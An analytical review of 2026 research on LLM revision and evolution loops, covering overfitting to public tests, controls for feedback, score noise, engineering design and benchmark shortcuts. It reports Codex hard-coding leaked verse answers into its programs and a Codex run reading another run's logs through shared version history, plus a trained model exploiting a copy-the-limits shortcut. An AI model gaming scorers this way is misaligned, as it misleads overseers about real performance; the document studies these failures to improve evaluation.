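Programming contests often publish a few test cases and rank entrants on private ones, which makes them a convenient check on revision loops. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoTrace, a collection of records of 121 runs from four open frameworks that work much like AlphaEvolve. Ten of its 16 tasks are optimisation problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and the loops had used only the public scores on these.

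Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs from 30 combinations of run and problem on AtCoder's private tests. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's programs gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though their public score had risen.

These results aren't enough to rank the frameworks. If the 30 combinations were spread evenly, each framework had seven or eight problems, and 30 per cent is only two or three of them. Another run of ShinkaEvolve on the same problem might also have ended differently. But the result does show that the private score can fall sharply while the public score rises, and that the drop can't be detected from the public score alone.

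The fitting may happen through edits that change a number in the program, such as a time limit or a cooling rate, and leave the method alone. This was the most common type of edit in the records, and such numbers are easy to adjust to particular test cases. However, Pelleriti and colleagues didn't test whether these edits caused the private losses.

### An answer leak and its repair

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compares a leaky scorer with a repaired one on the same task. The researchers run an app that helps people memorise the Quran. They needed a program that takes an error-ridden transcript of a recitation, identifies the verses, assigns each word to its verse, and rejects recordings that aren't recitation. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each wrote such a program three times, in runs of at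 most 30 experiments or an hour.

The score was the sum of three error rates, for detecting verses, splitting the transcript and rejecting other recordings, so lower was better. An empty program scored 2.0. In the first experiment, the scorer used the same 258 recordings throughout. Its failure report printed the correct verse numbers whenever a program got a recording wrong.

Codex's average error was 0.007, less than a tenth of Claude Code's 0.078. But Codex's final programs had 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's had none. One Codex program matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. After 13 experiments, about where Claude Code stopped, Codex's errors were between 0.026 and 0.044. Much of its lead therefore came later. The instructions didn't prohibit any of this.

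In the second experiment, Askarbekuly and colleagues let the loop use 151 recordings and kept 107 for a test they ran themselves. They removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the test and isolated each run from the others. The last column below leaves out the rejection error.

| Run | Training error | Test error | Test error on verses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
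| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The hard-coded verse numbers disappeared. Codex's training errors were still far too low, and in two runs the test error was about ten times as high. Yet its programs did slightly better than Claude Code's on the test recordings, with an average verse error of 0.085 against 0.121. A large gap between training and test scores shows that the training score is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the program is worse than one with a smaller gap.

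Codex's poor second run comes from one recording. The test set had only two recordings that weren't recitation, so wrongly accepting one added 0.5 to the total. The paper reports that Codex's average gap was 4.5 times Claude Code's and treats this as confirming its prediction. Without the rejection error, the average gaps barely differ, at 0.065 and 0.052.

Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four things at once, so we can't tell which of them stopped the memorising. The two changes that seem especially important are removing the answers from the reports, which left much less to copy, and testing on other recordings, where copying could not help.

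Isolating the runs was also necessary. During an early attempt at the second experiment, a Codex run found the logs of the first experiment and another agent's unfinished program through a shared version history. The team discarded that attempt and started again with a separate copy of the files for each run.

The best program, with a test error of 0.079, has since replaced the app's hand-built one, which had an error of 0.760. On verses alone the older program's error was 0.26, so the improvement is about threefold. The paper describes it as roughly tenfold, but 0.5 of the 0.760 again comes from a single wrongly accepted recording. A threefold improvement is still large on recordings the loop had never used, though 0.079 is slightly optimistic because the team chose the winner by its test score.

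### Random seeds and lucky records

If the rocket simulator draws new gusts for every run, a loop can't fit particular gusts, but it can still keep a design that scored well by luck. If luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points and the loop has tried 20 equally good designs, the best score so far will be about 19 points above their true average. A new design that is truly 10 points better than those designs then has only about a one-in-five chance of beating that score, so keep-best selection will usually discard it.

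The remedy is to rerun the old and new designs with the same fresh seeds. A strong gust lowers both scores, so much of the luck cancels out in the difference between them. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, that difference has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, compared with 14 when the designs fly in unrelated winds.

Coding agents have the same problem because their success on a task varies from one attempt to the next. An agent that solves a task half of the time has a 12.5 per cent chance of solving it three times in three attempts and so looking reliable. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a loop that revises an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control program around a language model). On one benchmark, the loop screens each new version with three attempts per task on a subset of the tasks, then retests promising versions with five attempts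 at each of the 89 tasks before building on them.

This protects against luck but not against fitting the 89 tasks, since both rounds use the same ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran other experiments with separate test tasks. On TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks, they revised the harness on 94 tasks and tested it once on 41 others, where success rose by 7.3 percentage points to 68.3 per cent. That is three more tasks, so chance could easily explain the gain. Their result on web tasks is much stronger. After a search using only artificial requests, success on the real ones rose from 43.5 to 93.0 per cent.

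### Gains on tasks outside the search

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on transfer. Wang and colleagues applied four methods for revising harnesses to two starting harnesses on two benchmarks, producing sixteen final agents. The benchmarks contain 97 customer-service tasks for a bank and 89 command-line tasks. The searches could use only the training and validation tasks. Afterwards, Wang and colleagues ran the original and final agents eight times on every task.

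The average success rate on the test tasks rose in ten of the sixteen cases. The two methods that concentrate on re-engineering the agent improved test results in seven of their eight cases. The other two, which distil lessons from earlier attempts, improved them in three of four cases with the harness whose source code they could edit, and in none of four with the harness whose core they couldn't change.

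Ten out of sixteen is weak evidence, because sixteen tosses of a fair coin produce ten or more heads 23 per cent of the time. Four of the sixteen changes are also tiny, each a difference of about one success in more than 200 attempts.

The sizes of the gains are more informative. Wang and colleagues report how much each group of tasks contributed to the overall change, and dividing that contribution by the group's share of the tasks gives the average change within the group. On the banking benchmark, success rose by an average of 2.6 points on the training tasks and 1.1 on the test tasks. On the command-line benchmark, it rose by 2.9 and 2.1. So roughly two-fifths to two-thirds of the training gain carried over to the test tasks. These averages are rough, since the benchmarks had only 27 and 20 test tasks, but they are consistent with the loops having both found real improvements and overfitted.

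Transfer to other benchmarks was less reliable. Wang and colleagues ran the banking agents on a wider customer-service benchmark and the command-line agents on a set of long programming tasks. Average success rose in only seven of the sixteen cases, including two of the eight command-line cases.

*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) reports steadier gains from smaller training sets. Borthwick's system, RoboPhD, uses a language model to write and revise complete agents. He tested it on data-science programming (100 training problems, 900 held out) and on finding scientific papers (66 training queries, 267 held out). He measured the held-out score at five points in each of four runs, from the starting agent to the final one, and it rose at every step.

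Like the first Quran experiment, this loop gave the model the correct answers to its training examples. Two differences could explain its better outcome. First, each round drew a new random batch of 14 or 20 examples and compared three agents on it, so a change that suited one batch was soon tested on another. A typical example came up only three to five times in a run. Second, the instructions named the held-out score as the goal and described the visible batch as a training signal. In its notes for one round, the model declined to write a special case for a quirk in one problem.

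Borthwick didn't run the system without the fresh batches or without the instructions, so the contribution of each is unknown. He checks for overfitting by looking for a held-out score that falls while the training results improve. This check would miss milder overfitting, where both scores rise but the gap between them widens. The agents also spent more money per query at each step, which may account for some of the gain.

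### What makes overfitting more or less likely

The more a proposal can store, the more closely it can fit individual test cases. A program can contain a separate branch for every case, as Codex's code did with its verse numbers and CORAL's did with its five filter settings. A rocket's file holds perhaps twenty dimensions, and the same rocket has to fly in all ten winds, though it can still suit those winds better than others. Loops that write controllers, plans or software therefore need more held-out cases than loops that size a part.

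The feedback also affects overfitting. Reading the scorer's code raised scores on the original signals far more than on unfamiliar ones, and no other comparison in these studies changed only one condition. The Quran and RoboPhD results suggest that correct answers in the feedback do the most harm when the loop reuses the same cases every round and the task doesn't reward performance on other cases.

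In both the signal experiment and the harness experiments, gains also held up better on fresh cases of the same kind than on cases of another kind. A team should therefore decide where it will use a design before choosing the held-out cases. For example, if the rocket may fly at a windier site, more recordings from the present site won't test it properly.

Unlike the recitation team, which had to label every recording by hand, simulator users can generate new test cases automatically. A wind model can produce a thousand new profiles, each requiring one simulator run, so a self-correction loop doesn't need to reuse any. New profiles still can't reveal an error in the drag equations, because every simulated flight uses the same equations.

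## Whether feedback or extra attempts produce the gain

Charts of revision loops usually plot the best score so far against the number of attempts. This line can only rise or stay level, so it goes up even if the model ignores every score it receives. Suppose a model designs ten rockets and luck alone decides how good each one is:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
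| Score | 62 | 57 | 66 | 60 | 65 | 59 | 69 | 61 | 55 | 66 |
| Best so far | 62 | 62 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

The first five and last five attempts both average 62 points, but the best score rises by seven points. If the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 5, the expected best score is 67.8 after five attempts, 69.7 after ten and 72.2 after thirty. It rises steeply and then flattens, much like a learning curve.

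The number of record scores is slightly more informative. Among independent attempts from the same distribution, attempt t sets a new record with probability 1/t, because the best of the first t is equally likely to be any of them. Ten attempts therefore produce 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.9 records on average, counting the first attempt, and a hundred produce 5.2. A loop that sets 20 records in a hundred attempts is almost certainly building on its earlier designs. But a script that makes small random changes and keeps the improvements would also set many records, so a high count doesn't show that the model used the feedback to choose its changes.

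### Controls that isolate feedback

To find out what feedback contributes, a team has to run the loop again with some part of it removed or replaced.

| Control | What the team does | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Starts every proposal from the original task, with the same number of simulator calls | The effect of seeing earlier designs and their results |
| Withheld scores | Shows the model its earlier designs without any results | The effect of the results alone |
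| Shuffled scores | Attaches the results to the wrong designs | Whether the model uses the link between a design and its result |
| Unchanged system | Scores the same system several times without revising it | How far the score moves by chance |
| Random revision | Replaces the model with random changes, under the same selection rule | The effect of the model's choice of changes |
| Classical optimiser | Gives a standard method the same parameters and simulator calls | Whether the task needs a language model |

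Withholding scores gives a better estimate of the benefit of feedback than shuffling them, because a model that trusts shuffled scores may do worse than it would with none. That would make real feedback look more valuable than it is. If a script restores the best design after each failure, the model can still infer something about the withheld scores from which design it finds in the file. The team would have to turn off this restoring too, or do it at random.

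### RocketBench's comparison with best-of-ten sampling

Simonds used independent sampling as a control and concluded that the models "genuinely learn from feedback", because revision scored higher than the best of ten separate attempts. On the altitude task, Claude 3.7 scored 74.79 with revision and 69.69 with independent sampling.

The two sides did not have the same number of attempts. The revision charts show each model's best of three runs of up to ten attempts, so the revision score comes from about thirty designs. Simonds seems to have picked one whole run rather than the highest of the three scores at each step, because DeepSeek v3's curve starts about five points below its average single attempt. Picking the best run afterwards still gives revision three chances at a high score.

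The published averages allow a rough correction for the number of attempts. If scores are normally distributed, the best of thirty attempts is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten is 1.54 above it, so going from ten attempts to thirty should increase the best score's lead over the mean by about a third.

| Model and task | Average attempt | Best of ten | Estimated best of thirty | Revision |
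|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, altitude | 62.14 | 69.69 | 72.2 | 74.79 |
| o1, altitude | 60.57 | 68.30 | 70.8 | 68–69 |
| DeepSeek v3, altitude | 57.3 | 63.28 | 65.2 | 66.71 |
| GPT-4o, altitude | 43.6 | 56.51 | 60.7 | 43–57 |
| o1, landing | 31.21 | 60.11 | 69.6 | 71.78 |
| Claude 3.7, landing | 28.54 | 56.59 | 65.8 | about 69 |
| DeepSeek v3, landing | 29.29 | 50.68 | 57.7 | 40–45 |

On this estimate, the extra attempts account for nearly half of Claude's 5.1-point lead on the altitude task. The remaining 2.6 points are too few to interpret, because the best-of-ten score would vary by about 3 points between batches. Revision beats the estimate in four of the seven rows and falls short in three. On the landing task, DeepSeek's revised designs scored lower even than its best of ten. On the altitude task, o1's score levelled off at 67.7 after thirty revisions, also below its best of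 ten, 68.3.

Typical scores are better evidence for feedback than the best score, because making more attempts tends to raise the best score even without feedback. In the thirty-attempt experiment, Claude's scores settled at about 75.7, while its independent attempts averaged 62.14. If the chart shows each attempt's score rather than the best score so far, as the falling scores in similar charts suggest, the record of earlier attempts clearly helped. But Claude could have improved by copying its highest-scoring design with small changes, which requires recognising a good score but not working out from the flight results what to change.

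### Two simple baselines for evolving programs

Systems like AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve add many components around the model, such as rules that choose which earlier programs it reads. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether these components are worthwhile by using two simpler baselines. In the independent baseline, the model writes many programs from the same prompt and a script keeps the best. In the sequential baseline, the model writes batches of programs over a few generations, reading some of the earlier programs before each new batch. A script picks those examples at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

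Independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve were each given $20 of model calls per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The two sampling baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

The count makes the baselines look slightly better than they are because it includes two ties, on problems where all the methods reached the same value. On the other problems, sequential sampling won four and lost three, one by only 0.00008. One win was on the eleven-dimensional sphere problem, where it placed 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve placed 402, both far behind AlphaEvolve's 593. ShinkaEvolve also ran only once on each problem, because the experiments were expensive. The results give little reason to think that the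 extra machinery helped at this budget, but they don't establish that the baselines are better.

Reading earlier programs may have helped a little. Sequential sampling beat independent sampling on four problems, lost on two and tied on three. A script chose the earlier programs at random, so any advantage didn't depend on selecting them by score.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that the prompt can matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing 26 circles contains the best known result and several hints from experts. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. If only one of the systems being compared had the hints, readers would mistake the effect of the experts' knowledge for an advantage of the search method.

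How the problem was stated mattered even more. In one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and the baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large.

### Tuning and replaying a finished run

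Pelleriti and colleagues, who collected the records of 121 evolution runs, tested how much of a run's later progress consists of adjusting numbers. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and had a language model list the adjustable numbers in each program, typically six, and suggest a range for each number. They then tuned these numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a classical method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. They allowed 24 evaluations per program and did not change the rest of the code.

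Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 programs, the paper compares the tuned score with the original run's final best score, and tuning matched or beat it in 13. In the most extreme case, a run on a point-placement problem had finished at 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its intermediate programs raised the score to 0.886.

So a classical tuning method that uses little compute could often have replaced the later revisions. It could not have replaced the whole run, because tuning started from a program that the language model had written, and the run had already used evaluations to find it. The result also fits the recorded edits. Changes to numbers were the most common, but the edits most likely to raise the score added an outside software library, made the program faster or changed its overall structure.

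The records also suggest that the models made poor use of their history. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of the repeated lines may be ones that many programs contain, but the steady growth is harder to explain that way.

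In their replay test, Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 moments at which a run had set a new record, and gave a model the prompt from each one ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original. Their median score was 76 per cent of the record.

The researchers' comparison doesn't support their conclusion that the gain is broadly reproducible from the same prompt, because it measures the new scores against the record itself and not against the improvement the record made. The prompt contains earlier programs, and if the one the model was revising had already scored 80 per cent of the record, a replay that scored 76 per cent reproduced none of the gain. Replays should also fall somewhat short of the record because the researchers chose these moments for their unusually high scores. Replaying the same prompts with the scores removed would add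 a direct control for feedback.

### Scores that move when nothing changes

A coding agent's score can shift without any revision. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much by having an agent based on DeepSeek v4 Pro work through the same 40 bug-fixing tasks four times with the same instructions, for each of three random seeds.

| Seed | Tasks the unchanged agent solved, out of 40, in four rounds | Change from first to last (percentage points) | Range (percentage points) |
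|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 27, 27, 26, 24 | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| 43 | 25, 26, 25, 24 | −2.5 | 5.0 |
| 44 | 25, 25, 26, 21 | −10.0 | 12.5 |

If the scores for seed 44 had come in the opposite order, a team might have reported a ten-point improvement from a method that had no effect.

Li and colleagues then tested three methods in which a language model reads records of the agent's attempts and writes advice into its instructions. They subtracted the unchanged agent's gain from each method's and counted the difference as a real improvement only if it exceeded the unchanged agent's range for that seed. Seven of the nine combinations of method and seed passed. With two other models, GLM and MiniMax, only three combinations did, and no method passed on every seed with every model.

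Even the seven passes are weaker evidence than they seem. Across the nine combinations, the revised agents gained 4.4 points on average and the unchanged agent lost 6.7, so most of the average difference of 11.1 points comes from the unchanged agent's decline. Subtracting that decline would be right if the model provider's service got worse during the experiment, but if the decline was chance, subtracting it adds the same error to all three methods that share a seed. Without the subtraction, the revised agent's gain exceeds the range in only three of the nine combinations.

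The range is also a lenient threshold. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the range of four scores averages about 2.1σ. The difference between two gains combines four scores and has a standard deviation of 2σ, so it would often exceed the threshold by chance.

Noise in the scores can also affect which candidates a search selects. Gideoni and colleagues compared methods that search for scaffolds, which are programs that combine several model calls to answer a question. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the searches evaluated each candidate three times. Every scaffold they selected did worse on the test problems than asking the model five or ten times and taking the most common answer. When the researchers evaluated the selected scaffolds ten times on the problems used in the search, the scores fell, which suggests that the searches had picked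 candidates that scored well by chance.

A deterministic simulator makes no random errors of this sort, but small changes in its inputs can have a similar effect. When Starostina and colleagues made their stent's struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner and rebuilt the simulation, the score changed by up to 0.003. They then treated any difference below 0.004 as noise, and their best design improved the score by 0.052.

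### What language models add in engineering design

The case for language models is stronger in engineering, where a designer's knowledge can save many simulations. Buonanno et al. and Starostina et al. each compare a language model with conventional optimisers. *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim et al., 2026) compares four language models against reinforcement learning at designing particle detectors.

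| Task | Simulations for the language model | Simulations for its rivals | Control for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy equipment | 50 per run | 300 per run | Random revision with the same selection rule |
| Stent | 15 | 15 | Shuffled results, without simulating the new designs |
| Particle detectors | 350 | No common budget | None |

In the energy study, the rival methods had larger budgets than the model, so extra attempts can't explain the model's lead. The most informative comparison is with an evolution strategy that changes one to three parameters at random and decides whether to keep each change by the same rule as the model.

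| Method | Runs within 1% of the best design | Median simulations to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 20.5 |
| Evolution strategy | 5 of 10 | 192 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0 of 10 | – |
| Random search | 0 of 10 | – |

Since the selection rule was the same, the model must have chosen better changes than the random script. It also had more information, because the simulator's output broke the cost down by technology, whereas the evolution strategy used only the total cost and whether the design was feasible. Part of the model's advantage may have been easy to obtain, because in this simulator a more efficient component costs nothing extra and the best design has every efficiency at its upper limit. An engineer could set all the efficiencies at once, while random changes have to find each one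 separately. A useful no-model baseline would fix the efficiencies at their limits and let a classical optimiser choose the rest of the design.

Buonanno and colleagues tested the effect of removing one source of knowledge, a file of prices and technical data. Without it, eight of ten Opus runs still came within 1 per cent of the best design, after a median of 19.5 simulations. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of reasoning about the results from that of design rules the models learnt in training.

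In the two unsuccessful Sonnet runs, feedback did harm. The model drew a conclusion about the heat pump from an early design that had no other source of heat, and never tested that conclusion again. Both runs ended with a design that had a larger heat pump than the best design and cost about €136,000 more over 25 years.

The best design costs about €8,000 less over 25 years than the evolution strategy's best, a difference the researchers consider minor compared with the uncertainty in their assumptions. Needing fewer simulations is the more useful result, but it matters less here because each simulation takes about seven seconds.

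### How much the stent redesign owed to feedback

GPT-6 Astra reduced the stent's strain score by 32 per cent with 15 simulations, and Tosca reduced it by 10 per cent with the same number. Tosca is an industrial program that reshapes a part by moving points on its surface. The two had different tasks, though. Astra worked directly on the score and its limits, while Tosca lowered a related measure of stress, couldn't change proportions such as strut length, and was given no information about two of the limits. Starostina and colleagues therefore don't claim that 10 per cent is the best an expert could achieve with Tosca.

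Three quarters of Astra's gain came from its first three designs, which it proposed together after seeing only the results for the original stent. The best of them lowered the score by 24 per cent, so feedback on Astra's own designs can account for at most the remaining eight percentage points. The study did not include a run of fourteen independent proposals, which would have shown how much of that remainder depended on feedback.

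It does have a shuffled control, in which the researchers replayed the run up to a chosen round, then let Astra continue twice from the real results and twice from results swapped between the stent's bends. When asked after the first round which bends would be most strained in its next designs, Astra gave 18 answers in each condition. With swapped results, 14 of the 18 were among the five bends that the false results listed as most strained, and only one was among the five that really were most strained. With real results, 12 of the 18 were among the true five.

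Astra's changes also differed just before the best design, where both continuations with real results targeted bends that actually were highly strained and neither continuation with swapped results did. Even with only two continuations of each kind, this is good evidence that Astra uses the results to choose its changes. The researchers didn't simulate the new designs, so the control gives no evidence that using the results improved the stent. Feedback also had little left to gain at this stage, since the corrections to single bends in the original run were too small to change the score by more than the noise.

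### Particle detectors and refinement by a second optimiser

Zoccheddu and colleagues gave each model the best designs so far and asked for a new one. A script corrected any proposal that broke the rules, and then the simulator scored the design. For a calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles, the score subtracts penalties when the measurements miss any of four precision targets. Equally spaced sensors have a total penalty of 15.4, calculated from the published precisions. The models reduced it to between 4.5 and 8.9 in 350 attempts, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.7.

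The models did much better than equal spacing without training on the task, but the script's corrections may account for part of the improvement. Applying the same corrections to random proposals would have been a simple test of this. The comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't hold the number of simulations equal, so it provides little evidence about which method is more efficient.

In another version, a classical optimiser adjusted the sensor positions in each of 100 proposals, with 100 steps per proposal. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the penalty fell from 4.5 to 0.9, almost as low as with reinforcement learning. This took about 10,000 simulator calls instead of 350, so we can't attribute all of the gain to combining the methods. The GPT-OSS-120B result also looks wrong, because the reported best design after adjustment has a penalty of 57. That is worse than equal spacing, and keep-best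 selection should have ruled it out.

### When classical optimisers catch up

A language model's head start matters most when there are many parameters and few simulations. Starostina and colleagues also tested a single bend of the stent with only four adjustable values. Over five seeds, Bayesian optimisation reduced the strain by between 8.6 and 15.4 per cent. The best sessions of four language models reduced it by 19 to 22 per cent, but they were selected from 20 sessions with six models, so the comparison is again between selected best results and ordinary runs. Only one model met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, beating the median Bayesian run in two of its three sessions.

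Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, studied how to tune machine-learning settings. According to Starostina and colleagues' summary, classical optimisers beat a language model searching alone. The best method was a hybrid that gave the model the internal state of CMA-ES, a classical optimiser that uses earlier trials to learn which directions to search.

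Starostina and colleagues cite a similar result from work on calibrating engineering simulators. A language model with access to the physical meaning of the parameters was well ahead at first, but its lead was gone after about fifteen evaluations. The best approach was to use the language model to choose the starting point and a classical optimiser to continue from there.

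## What a high score shows about reasoning

When a loop produces a rocket that climbs to within a metre of its target height, people may conclude that the model understands rocketry. That conclusion combines four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The design works in the simulator | It still scores well with fresh random seeds and finer numerical settings, and inspection finds no exploit |
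| The model found the design by using the feedback | It does worse with the same number of attempts when the team withholds the results |
| The model can do the same on new problems | It succeeds on held-out problems that no fixed answer or simple rule can solve |
| The model's explanation of the design is correct | Each step of the reasoning holds, and changing only the cause it names has the effect it predicts |

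A model can propose the right design for the wrong reason. Suppose a rocket is meant to reach 3,000 metres but climbs to 3,150. The model enlarges the fins and says their extra weight will hold the rocket back. The new version reaches 3,001 metres. But the larger fins add only 20 grams, and their drag causes almost all of the drop in height. Two more simulations would show this. The old rocket with 20 grams of ballast reaches 3,145 metres, and a rocket with the larger fins but the old weight reaches 3,006. A team that believed the explanation might later make the fins from a lighter material and expect to regain most of the height.

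### A result that a copying rule could match

In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) trained a language model to a very high score on held-out problems, then found that a rule that used no model scored almost as well. The problems come from the design of neutron instruments, which direct a beam of neutrons at a material to study its structure. A neutron guide is a long channel with reflective walls that carries neutrons from their source towards the sample.

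In the guide problems, the model chooses three numbers: the entrance width, the exit width and the quality of the reflective coating. McStas, the field's standard simulator, traces many random neutrons through the guide and reports on the beam that emerges. The model can then revise its design, with a limit of ten turns.

The task was to get as many neutrons as possible within two limits, one on the beam's angular spread and one on the width of the exit. Ding and Do trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, by reinforcement learning on the simulator's scores. Its pass rate rose from 18.0 to 98.7 per cent. A model four times as large had a pass rate of 77.3 per cent without this training.

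The prompt stated both limits, however, and the best designs were right at them. A rule that copied both limits into the design passed 96.3 per cent. On 150 problems that both attempted, the trained model passed 149 and the rule passed 147.

Held-out problems couldn't expose this shortcut, because the copying rule works as well on new problems as on old ones. The trained model could solve new problems of this kind, but solving them didn't require skill in design. Its pass rate would be much the same whether it had learnt the copying rule or something more sophisticated.

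An earlier version of the task was even easier. One fixed design passed 52.3 per cent of its held-out problems, the same as a model that Ding and Do had trained to imitate its own successful attempts.

### The admission test and the shortcuts it misses

Ding and Do now accept a new kind of task only after they have tried to solve it without a model in three ways:

- They apply one fixed design to every problem, and search for the fixed design that passes most often.
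- They write rules that calculate a design from the numbers in the prompt.
- They take the known solution to each problem and apply it to all the others.

A task qualifies only if the starting design solves none of the problems, no copying rule works, and the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the best fixed design's pass rate is no more than 20 per cent. On one accepted task, the best fixed design passed 19 of 150 problems, or 12.7 per cent. The upper bound was 18.0 per cent, so the task only just qualified.

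Ding and Do treat a rule differently if it contains the relevant physics. A formula that calculates the guide's dimensions from the laws of optics uses the knowledge the task is meant to test, so its success doesn't disqualify the task. They report the formula's pass rate next to the model's.

The test depends on a thorough search for fixed designs. On one task, the best design on a coarse grid passed 12 per cent of problems, but a design between the grid points passed 51 per cent. Small samples cause the opposite error and overstate the best design's pass rate. With hundreds of candidates and only 25 problems, much of the best design's score is due to luck. On the original guide task, the best fixed design's pass rate fell from 20 to 13.3 per cent when the sample grew to 150 problems.

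Even a thorough search can miss a shortcut that relies on a class of designs rather than a single design. In one task, the model had to reproduce the beam from a hidden design of a bender, a curved guide that removes neutrons with short wavelengths. On about a quarter of the problems, the hidden design removed no neutrons, so any guide that let them all through would pass. No single design passed more than 10.7 per cent of the problems, so the test accepted the task.

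Ding and Do discovered the fault by counting the different designs in a model's successful attempts. Its 141 passes used only 42 different designs, one of which appeared 17 times. After the repair, a trained model passed 227 problems with 63 different designs, which is slightly more repetition than before. They argue that repetition is natural in this task because both of its targets depend on a single cutoff wavelength. That is reasonable, but it means the count is useful only for flagging a task for closer examination, not for deciding whether the task is sound.

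The test also covers only the rules someone thought to write. A trained model may find a shortcut in the prompt that the researchers missed, just as they initially missed the two printed limits.

### Results on the replacement task

In the replacement task, called guide match, the environment simulates a hidden guide and tells the model how wide the resulting beam is and how much it spreads. The model must match both figures to within 5 per cent. The prompt contains no number that the model can usefully copy. Training used guides 6 to 12 metres long, and held-out problems used guides 12.5 to 16 metres long.

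The classical method in the table is coordinate descent, which adjusts one parameter at a time and keeps the changes that help.

| Method | Turns or simulations per problem | Problems passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed design | 1 | 4.0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | up to 10 | 11.3 |
| Coordinate descent | 10 | 13.3 |
| Trained model, pass/fail reward only | up to 10 | 16.7 |
| Physics formula alone | 1 | 27.7 |
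| Trained model, second training seed | up to 10 | 69.0 |
| Coordinate descent | 30 | 73.7 |
| Trained model, first training seed | up to 10 | 76.7 |
| Physics formula, then coordinate descent | 10 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no training on the task | up to 10 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no training on the task | up to 10 | 99 |

Most rows use the same 300 problems. The two frontier models attempted the first 100, and the trained model passed 76 of those. Ding and Do measured the best fixed design on 150 problems.

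These results are good evidence that the trained model can solve new problems of this kind. No fixed design passes nearly as many problems, and the model's 230 passes used 225 different designs. However, the model does less well on problems further from those it was trained on. On a separate set of 150 problems beyond the training ranges, it passed 45.3 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent before training.

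The evidence about the training method is weaker, because repeat runs can give quite different results. Ding and Do trained models on three other tasks, with gains of 18 to 53 points, but ran each only once. When they trained one model on three tasks together and repeated the run with a new seed, the pass rate on one task was 55.0 per cent in the first run and 2.3 per cent in the second.

The gain also depended on the scoring formula. A design earns 0.25 points for each of three basic checks: its parameters are valid, the simulation finishes and enough neutrons reach the detector. After that, its reward is

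reward = 0.75 + 0.25 · min(r, 2)

where r is the allowed error divided by the design's larger error. A design that misses a target by 10 per cent has r = 0.5 and earns 0.875, while one that misses by 6 per cent earns about 0.96. Both fail, but the model can learn that the second is closer.

With a pass/fail reward, the final pass rate was 16.7 per cent. The training algorithm compares eight proposals for the same situation and makes the better ones more likely, so it learns nothing if all eight earn the same reward. Rewards typically differed in only about 4 per cent of these groups under pass/fail, compared with roughly 60 to 90 per cent under partial credit. Each version had only one training run, but the 60-point gap between them is much larger than the 8-point gap between the two seeds.

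Ding and Do also checked whether the successful designs still passed when the simulated neutrons were generated from a different random seed. Each problem had one fixed seed, so a design could pass partly by fitting that seed's noise. They regraded all 230 successful designs with three fresh seeds. Eighty per cent of the designs passed every time, 5 per cent failed every time, and 88 per cent of all reruns passed. With a fresh seed, the overall pass rate could therefore drop from 76.7 to about 67 per cent. The true drop is probably smaller, because some designs that narrowly failed the first time would now pass.

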